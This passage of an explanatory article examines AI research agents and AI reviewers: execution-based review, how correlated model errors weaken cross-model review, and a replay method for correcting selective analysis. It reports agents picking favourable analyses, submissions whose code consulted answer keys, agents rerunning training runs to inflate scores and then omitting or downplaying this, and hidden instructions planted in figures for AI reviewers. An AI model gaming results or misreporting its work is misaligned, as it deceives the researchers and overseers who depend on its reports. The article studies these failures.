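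The corrected drafts were an unusually hard test, however, because they openly disclosed the limitation. The referees objected to it anyway. The journal's editor, itself an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The objection may have described the study accurately, but it would not have helped an editor identify misleading papers. Text-only referees might do better at separating flawed papers from unrelated sound ones.

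The journal also tried execution-based review, at first by accident. When its credit ran out and the referees stopped working, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that none of the code did what the paper described. In one submission, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script substituted the right answer whenever an attempt failed.

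Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper. These cases show that reading the code can expose serious errors quickly. They can't be used to calculate recall or a false positive rate, because nobody had established in advance which submissions were flawed.

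A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones.

On this evidence, the referees look much more useful than they do from the ratio of 1.1 alone. A criticism such as "the effect may come from one unusual group" is weak evidence by itself, but it describes a test that someone can run. The referees' labels helped in choosing which tests to run first, but an editor who tested only the criticisms labelled major would have missed almost a quarter of those that mattered. The scripts could also contain mistakes, and the rates may not apply to criticisms that are hard to express as code.

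### How 99% recall can go with a nearly worthless flag

CRED's 99% and the journal's ratio of 1.1 can both be true, because the ratio divides recall by the share of sound papers flagged. A reviewer that found 99% of errors but also flagged 90% of sound papers would have a ratio of 1.1. If it flagged only 10% of sound papers, the ratio would be 9.9. If 20% of papers were flawed, a flag would be right about 22% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second.

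High recall makes a clean review informative. Even for the reviewer that flags 90% of sound papers, only about 2% of the papers it passes would be flawed. But it would pass only 8% of all papers, so people would still have to check the other 92%.

The reviewers and tasks also differed. The journal's referees read text for a few cents per review, while the 99% came from the strongest configuration that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested. CRED measured whether a reviewer could find an error of a known type, whereas the journal's referees had to recognize that an author had already dealt with one. The best current reviewers probably miss few isolated errors of familiar types, but anyone who wants to reject papers based on their reviews needs to know how often they flag sound work.

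### Scores from reading alone

Overall scores are harder to check than individual criticisms. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, all 21 configurations of hosted text-only judges failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. This suggests their scores depended on something other than the argument, perhaps the vocabulary.

The same study used text-only judges for one of its main findings. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, without seeing who wrote them. They rated the agents' papers about two points higher for experimental rigor and for how well the claims matched the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise described the agents' research as rigorous but in need of human guidance.

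I would put little weight on the rigor score. The judges could not see whether the code did what the papers claimed, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers.

The small novelty gap is doubtful for a similar reason. In a separate comparison of work on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), 90% of 166 papers accepted at major conferences introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Accepted papers have met a higher bar than preprints, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

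Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer that relies on the text. Torres (2026), in the AI and science newsletter issue *No. 036*, cites cases documented by Retraction Watch in which published figures contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Such instructions do not directly change the evidence an editor gets from running the code, although someone could also hide instructions in code comments or data files.

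### When the code is right and the conclusion is wrong

Execution-based review is weakest on errors of interpretation. *A Society of AI Scientists* examined 552 abstracts that reported null results, meaning the test found no statistically significant effect. In 68% of them, the agent treated this as proof that there was no effect.

Suppose a small version of the blood pressure study finds an average drop of 3 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of 1 to a drop of 7. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes a drop of 7 mmHg, which would matter to patients. The study could therefore fairly report "no clear evidence of an effect", but not that "the drug has no effect". A reviewer that reran the analysis would get the same interval and could accept either wording. To catch the mistake, it would have to compare the wording with the interval,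 which it can do without running any code.

Referees at the agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions, so they did look for problems of this sort. Catching other misreadings requires knowing how an experiment could have failed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a provider's server returns when it receives too many requests, and interpreted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Rerunning the plotting script would have produced the same plot, because the errors were in the output files.

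## Whether a second model catches what the first one missed

If the agents that mistook rate-limit errors for a "collapse" had asked another copy of their model to check the plot, it might well have made the same mistake. Cross-model review is meant to avoid this, but the evidence only partly supports it. Some of the benefit credited to using a different model may come from using a better one.

### Four kinds of independence

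A reviewer can be independent of the agent that did the work in several ways, and tests of cross-model review often change more than one of them at once. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates four:

- A reviewer in a fresh session sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. If the agent in the blood pressure study noted that the data file looked clean, a reviewer that reads the note may not open the file.
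- A reviewer with no memory of earlier reviews reads the work once. A model that has to look again in the same conversation may repeat its first verdict, or invent objections because the request implies that it missed something.
- A reviewer that does not defer to the author is free to contradict it. Song describes a pilot in which a verifier and then a director could see the earlier conclusions, and they only confirmed them.
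- A different model has different weights and usually somewhat different training data, so it may not share the author's gaps.

Only the last of these requires a second model. Anyone can get the others by opening a new session of the original model and pasting in only the work. A fair test of cross-model review therefore compares it with such a session, not with an agent rereading its own conversation.

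### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

Suppose two reviewers miss an error with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation r. The chance that both miss it is

m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The product m₁·m₂ is the chance if the reviewers fail independently. The rest is the extra risk from their tendency to fail on the same errors. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, the formula gives:

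| r | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The value r = 0.25 is only illustrative. It comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which models judged whether fixed statements were true. Reviewing a paper is a different task, and r could be higher or lower there.

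### How much models' mistakes overlap

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They asked the models directly and also used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25 for the models' own answers and 0.28 for one type of probe.

Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one type of probe, the correlation (r) was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is small because, although changing the family may lower r, about half of the shared errors came from the m₁·m₂ term in the formula, which depends only on how accurate the two models are.

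Adding a more accurate second reviewer can therefore catch more errors than adding one whose misses are less correlated with the first's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30% of errors. If the second also misses 30%, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.26, then 14.5% of errors go undetected by both. If the second misses only 20%, that share falls to 12.6%, even with a higher r of 0.36.

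Models also tend to be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages leave out how often both models were wrong, so they are not estimates of r. Random picking is also a weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Still, shared errors matter for review because two checkers that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other.

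More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models grade more generously when the work comes from a model that makes similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The bias extended beyond models from the same family, so choosing a reviewer from another developer may not remove it.

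A plausible reason for the trend is that weak models fail for many reasons, some specific to one model, and better training removes many of these. The remaining errors are concentrated in questions that are hard for every model, or where the text all developers train on repeats the same misconception. Some of the overlap may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because two good models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong.

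Better reviewers can still miss fewer errors together. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and r is 0.5, then 5.5% of errors get past both, compared with 14% in the table. But the second reviewer catches only 45% of what the first missed, down from 53%.

Newer models show the same overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several systems grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. Jev, one of two classifiers in the test, returns only a probability for each permitted grade, while the language models reason before answering. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer. Independent errors would give 50.3%. More expensive models from the same developers also repeated these errors. Some of this overlap may come from unwritten grading conventions that the human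 raters followed and every system would miss.

### Pooling reviews of research papers

Different models find different errors in research papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71. All the general-purpose models together found 91, and two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test across eight fields in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. Six models together caught 83.3% of planted errors, while the best one caught 71.6%.

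Pooling reviewers' comments cannot lower recall, but it also combines their false alarms. The 11 configurations on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were correct. Neither did Nguyen and colleagues, although false positives were the most common reason users of their public review tool downvoted comments.

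AI reviewers also repeat each other more than people do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by models from three developers. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Part of the gap arises because the AI reviewers raised about four points each and the people about nine. The same number of shared points makes up a larger share of the possible pairs when the lists are short.

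The choice of reviewer can matter more than the number of reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same one-sentence prompt and a set of astrophysics papers with planted errors. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The researchers' own system, which combines models from three developers with tools such as computer algebra, found 70.6%. On machine learning papers, however, it did no better than GPT-5.5 alone with detailed instructions.

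### Two reviews from one model, or one each from two

A pool of six models has six chances to find an error, so comparing it with one review is not quite fair. Song's experiment compares pairs of reviews instead.

According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each item, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song tried ten arrangements, which varied the model, the session and whether the reviewer saw the original request. Song ran each arrangement three times on every item, for 900 sessions.

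Among single reviews, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but this was not significantly higher than Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the conversation that had produced it, so the fresh session made little difference. Asking Claude to review the work a second time in that conversation gave the lowest score, 21.7%, the only one significantly different from the fresh-session score. All the scores are low partly because Song counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms.

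The pairs differed more. Each review below took place in a fresh session, and the reviewer saw only the work. The last two rows leave out one item because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 items | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

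The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews (a 4-point lead, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10). A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so much of the mixed pair's advantage over Claude could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of using a different model. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only two errors to the mixed pair's 85.

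The counts also give an estimate of r for a real review task. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86 and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so r is about 0.31. Part of this correlation arises because some errors are harder to find than others.

Song audited the session records before the analysis and excluded 44 of them. Thirty came from one run in which Claude reviewed its own work in the same conversation. Most of the findings in that run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be genuine model output. The other 14 were failed calls to GPT-5.4 or Gemini, which the original scoring had counted as reviews that found nothing. The comparison of pairs does not use the excluded Claude run, but the remaining Claude records also lack the model's raw output, so nobody can fully check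 the 42.7% figure.

Another reason that figure may be too low is that Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English, while the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. Chance also affected the results, since Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, two Claude reviews found 30.0–42.7% of the errors and mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7%. The ranges don't overlap, which supports the main result, but the headline figures are the highest in each range.

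None of the 30 items was a research paper with data and a statistical analysis, so the percentages may not apply to research agents. Claude had the higher F1 on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials. This might be a reason to use different models to check an agent's scripts and its paper, but Song did not test whether the differences were significant.

A second model also has gaps in its own knowledge. Song's keyword search found 136 false alarms in which GPT-5.4 or Gemini flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A reviewer with older training data could make the same mistake about a recent dataset that a research agent used.

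### When the reviewer can change the work

A false alarm does more damage if the reviewer can act on it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 116 programming problems. One model drafted a solution, and a reviewer that could not run code read the problem and the draft and returned a final program. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the program worked.

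| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the stronger programmer. Its reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts fixed far more than they broke, but GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's drafts made the results worse. Both changes were statistically significant, but the difference between the final scores, 104 and 96, was not.

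Most of the gain in the first row was possible without a second model. GPT-5.5 added 15 passes by reviewing its own drafts, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them. Claude working alone passed 106 problems, more than either cross-model pair, so anyone who could choose the writer would have done best to use Claude without a review.

The harm in the last row depends on how good the drafts already were. Only ten of Claude's drafts failed, while 106 worked. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of the failures and broke 12% of the working programs. At those rates, review would fix as many programs as it broke only if about 29% of the drafts were faulty. Reviewing mostly sound papers raises the same problem of false alarms, but here each false alarm can replace correct work with an error.

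The reviewer also had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged unnecessary rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a running median with one that failed. Some fixes were trivial, such as when Claude removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the solution.

A research agent can avoid much of this harm by asking the second model for criticisms and keeping the original analysis until a test supports a change. A reviewer that rewrites the blood pressure script without running it could introduce a new bug into code that now looks double-checked.

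### What agreement is worth

Suppose 20% of an agent's claims are wrong, and each reviewer misses 30% of the wrong claims and objects to 10% of the correct ones. If one reviewer passes a claim, the chance that it is wrong drops from 20% to 7.7%. If a second reviewer also passes it, the chance drops to 2.7% if the reviewers' errors are independent, or to 4.1% if their misses and their false alarms are each correlated at r = 0.25. The second review still helps when errors are correlated, but the remaining risk is about 50% higher than with independent reviewers.

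Adding more reviewers also helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about as much as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

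All nine models agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong on the same item. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings, but the result still shows that unanimous agreement does little to guarantee a correct answer.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar problem with pairs of models. On three of their harder datasets, 8–37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the rate was under 3%. Half of the statements in these tests were false, so the rates would probably be lower for a research paper in which most claims are true.

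They also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Each model separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check doesn't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

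Disagreement is more useful because at least one of the models must be wrong, so a person or a test program can check the point where they differ. But in the tests with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

Two reviewers can also miss the same error because they have the same incomplete evidence. If both read the blood pressure paper and neither opens the data file, neither will find the zeros, however different their training was. Every system missed seven of Litvak's 100 errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged that the authors might have left out other measures. Another model reading the same paper would probably not have flagged it either, and even if it had, only a record of everything the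 authors tried could have shown whether they had.

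## How agents select favourable analyses, and how replaying them corrects for it

An agent that tries many outcome measures and reports only the best one can produce a paper in which every number is accurate and reproducible. The p-value is still misleading, because its meaning depends on how the agent chose that analysis.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a sound test of a nonexistent effect comes out significant 5% of the time. That rate holds only if nobody looked at the results before choosing the test. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests of a blood pressure drug that does nothing. The chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one is significant 64% of the time. Tests on the same patients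 usually have correlated results, which lowers the 64%, but it stays well above 5%.

The agent can select a favourable analysis even if it runs only one test and doesn't intend to mislead anyone. It might plot the readings, see that blood pressure fell most among patients over 65, decide that older patients are the sensible group to study, and test only them. If blood pressure had happened to fall most among younger patients, the agent could have chosen them for an equally good reason. Either test would be defensible on its own, but the chance pattern that led the agent to choose it would also make its result significant.

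Researchers who run many tests usually apply a *multiplicity correction*. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This works if someone fixed the list of tests before seeing the data. An agent correcting its own work counts only the tests it ran. In the example with older patients it ran one, so the correction would leave the p-value unchanged, although different data would have led the agent to a different test. A valid list would have to include every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset.

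### Significant findings where there is nothing to find

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data from a trial of an employment support programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each of the 100 datasets had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and the agent could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

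GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so GPT-6 Luna almost certainly searched through subgroups or model settings as well. The tests themselves were sound, since 4.1–5.9% of results were significant when the researchers ran GPT-6 Luna's programs on new data with no effects, close to the expected 5%.

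Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a multiplicity correction to nearly all of their significant findings, for a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. Luna corrected only 58% of its findings. But no agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its headline result, and only 7–25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in their opening. Someone who copied only the headline p-value into a table would therefore have missed the correction, though the full report might have warned them.

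The prompt asked for a finding, so these rates don't show how often agents select results when someone asks them a neutral question.

### How the replay correction works

Researchers can reset an agent's memory and see what it would have done with different data, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly the results influenced the agent's choice of analysis, without having to know how the agent searches.

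The agent finishes its analysis as usual and produces a p-value and the code that calculates it. The researchers then draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each one. A subsample is *favorable* if the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the one the agent reported. Next, they rerun the agent on many subsamples, favorable and unfavorable, with the original prompt and no memory of the earlier run, and record whether it chooses the same analysis each time. Two analyses count as the same if they share a statistical model, population, outcome and null hypothesis (the claim of no effect that the test tries to reject), even if their code differs.

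If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable subsamples, the results did not influence the choice and the p-value needs no correction. If it chooses the analysis more often on favourable subsamples, the p-value is too low.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Let S be the event that the agent selects this analysis, and F the event that the analysis gives a p-value of p or lower. An ordinary p-value relies on P(F) = p when there is no effect. But readers see the analysis only because the agent selected it, so they need the probability of F given S:

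P(F | S) = P(F) × P(S | F) / P(S) = p × λ

The *selection multiplier*, λ, is how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favorable, divided by how often it picks it overall.

Suppose the blood pressure agent reports p = 0.03 for patients over 65. In the replays, it picks that analysis on 60% of the favorable subsamples and 25% of the time overall. Then λ = 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is no longer significant. (These numbers are invented.)

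The 25% is a weighted average, because the researchers deliberately replay the agent on more favorable subsamples than would occur by chance. If the drug did nothing, only 3% of datasets would be favorable, so the 60% rate on favorable subsamples gets a weight of 0.03 and the rate of about 24% on the others gets a weight of 0.97. The weighted average is therefore 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.24 ≈ 0.25.

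The formula also gives the right answer for the 20 tests. An agent that always reports the lowest of 20 independent p-values reports any particular test 5% of the time overall, but 64% of the time when that test's p-value is 0.05 or less. λ is therefore about 12.8, and the formula corrects a reported p-value of 0.05 to 0.64.

### Assumptions and cost

The correction covers only the agent's choices, so the prompt must stay fixed, and nobody may write or revise it in response to the data. A researcher who reads the first result and asks the agent to look again has added a choice that the replays don't repeat. The same is true of someone who runs 150 analyses and publishes one.

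The p-value also has to be valid for an analysis chosen in advance, at least in large samples. The data must consist of independent units, such as patients or whole hospitals, which rules out most time series and maps. The agent must choose the analysis often enough for replays to measure the rate, but a prompt like "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis each time.

Replaying also assumes that the agent's choices depend on the results in a similar way in small and large samples. This may not hold, because a pattern the agent notices among 2,000 patients can be lost in noise among 200. More replays would measure the agent's behavior on small samples more precisely but wouldn't remove the difference from its behavior on large ones.

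Gunsilius and colleagues call their assumption about honesty "trust your agent". It requires the agent's code to do what it is supposed to, and the agent to describe its analysis accurately and judge correctly whether two analyses match. This is a lot to assume, given that two-thirds of the submissions in *Into the Unknown* had a mismatch between the paper and its code. Gunsilius and colleagues recommend having a stronger model check a weaker one's matches, but this doesn't address errors in the code or in the agent's description of its analysis.

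The subsamples also have to look like real data. In early tests, agents noticed that the documentation gave a different sample size from the data and spent time trying to explain the gap, so the researchers now change the sample size in the documentation to match. They draw subsamples without repeating any participant, because an agent might react to duplicates.

Almost all the cost comes from the replays. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the analysis code took to run. The agent simulations described below used 240 to 640 replays for each reported result, and the two applications to real questions used 1,000 and about 3,000. At roughly $10 per agent, as in Gao and Xiao's finance study, 640 replays would cost about $6,400, though a cheaper model or shorter task would reduce this. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays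 between favourable and other subsamples cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

### Tests where the truth is known

Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the method on a simple program whose selection rule they knew. The program picked the lowest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so about 22% of its results would be significant by chance. With 200 replays per dataset, the correction reduced that rate to 4.2%, and its conclusions matched those of the exact formula in 98% of cases.

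They then tested GPT-6 Luna on the simulated trial and on data from three published economics experiments. For two of the experiments, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, and for the third they added an invented treatment, so there was again no effect to find. Finally, they simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment. A corrected result counted as significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its p-value was below 0.05.

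| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% expected |
| Three real datasets, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% expected |
| Employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings. The 5.1% rate represents five of 99 datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. In the simulated trial with no effect, the agent picked its original analysis again in 10.1% of the favourable replays and 0.31% of the others. The median λ was 19, and multiplying a p-value of 0.03 by that would raise it to 0.57.

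For 19 of the 99 datasets, the agent never chose its original analysis again in 640 replays. The method can't estimate a correction for these datasets, so it treats their results as not significant. This avoids a false positive when there is no effect, but it would also discard a real finding that the agent rarely looks for.

The method missed about half of the smaller real effects. In 12 of those 99 datasets, the agent had chosen an outcome that the programme did not affect, so no correction could have made its finding true. A plan fixed in advance would have detected more effects with the same data and no replays, but only if its author had known to test employment at 12 months. The agent could also explore half the data and test its choice once on the other half, but this leaves a smaller sample for the test.

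### Immigration and the minimum wage

In the first of two applications to real questions, GPT-6 Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. The prompt was written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to open a brief on immigration and support for welfare with the "most compelling finding".

The agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose the one about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In its log, the agent described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It reported that where immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, with p = 0.0123.

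In the replays, the agent chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. That gives λ = 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding stayed significant even though the results had clearly influenced the choice. Multiplying the uncorrected p-value by the number of questions, six, would have given 0.074. The correction is less certain here because the theory requires subsamples that are small compared with the full data, and each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries.

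The second application used a well-known dataset collected by economists David Card and Alan Krueger. It covers 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. The agent had to compare the change in employment between the two states and report the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. GPT-6 Luna found that the wage increase had raised employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025).

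Across about 3,000 replays, the agent chose that analysis on 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of others. The corrected p-value was 0.043, but its upper bound was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the stricter test. The agent could measure employment in several ways and choose whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. It chose each main option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it did not.

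Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the replayed analyses methodologically sound, so the researchers detected the selection only when they compared the agent's choices across datasets.

GPT-6.1 Sol analyzed the same restaurants and tried to correct for its search by counting 26 tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But its count ranged from 6 to 194 on the subsamples, and in 25–36% of replays it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The list was therefore too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for it was enough to make the result non-significant. The replays produced 129 distinct analyses, and correcting for 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

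Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, had a λ of almost exactly 1. It wrote that it had not led with the most compelling result because picking the lowest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have been following an analysis from its training data, but λ was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. However, the same model reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect.

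### Stable estimates, different verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found much less sign of selection in the agents' estimates. They asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times.

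Giving the agents an anti-immigration researcher's prior belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Among the human teams, researchers' views on immigration had been associated with their results. When a prompt explicitly told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates again barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent omitting, rather than loosening, its rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

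Part of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues examined all the estimates in a run, and Claude Code produced an average of 53 per run under the neutral prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues examined only the result the agent put forward. An agent can produce the same 53 estimates under either prompt and emphasize different ones, so stable estimates don't rule out selective analysis. The flipped verdicts look like selection at a later stage. The replay correction would not fix this, because it adjusts the p-value of one test and doesn't check whether a verdict based on dozens of estimates is fair.

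Asking for a strong result seems to influence current agents more than giving them an opinion. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, GPT-6 Luna ignored pro- and anti-immigration personas. But it selected results on similar immigration data when the prompt asked for the most compelling finding.

Results differ between models even when the prompt and task stay the same. In that repeated experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent found a significant effect that matched its persona's beliefs.

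The effect of the task is harder to isolate because the prompts for the two tasks also differed. Sonnet 5.5 selected favourable results in the simulated trial but not in the restaurant data, where a standard analysis was available. A newer model or a neutral prompt may reduce selection, but an agent's good record on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

### The best of many nearly identical runs

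Selective analysis can also happen without p-values. In machine learning, the result is often a score that varies between training runs. If that variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs with the same settings will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true mean.

The research group Epoch AI caught agents exploiting this variation in a test called InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The testers compared the models' results with those of a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

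When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Both agents recognized in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

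Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% when the testers adjusted for its slower training and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop is due to selection. The test also covered only one research problem.

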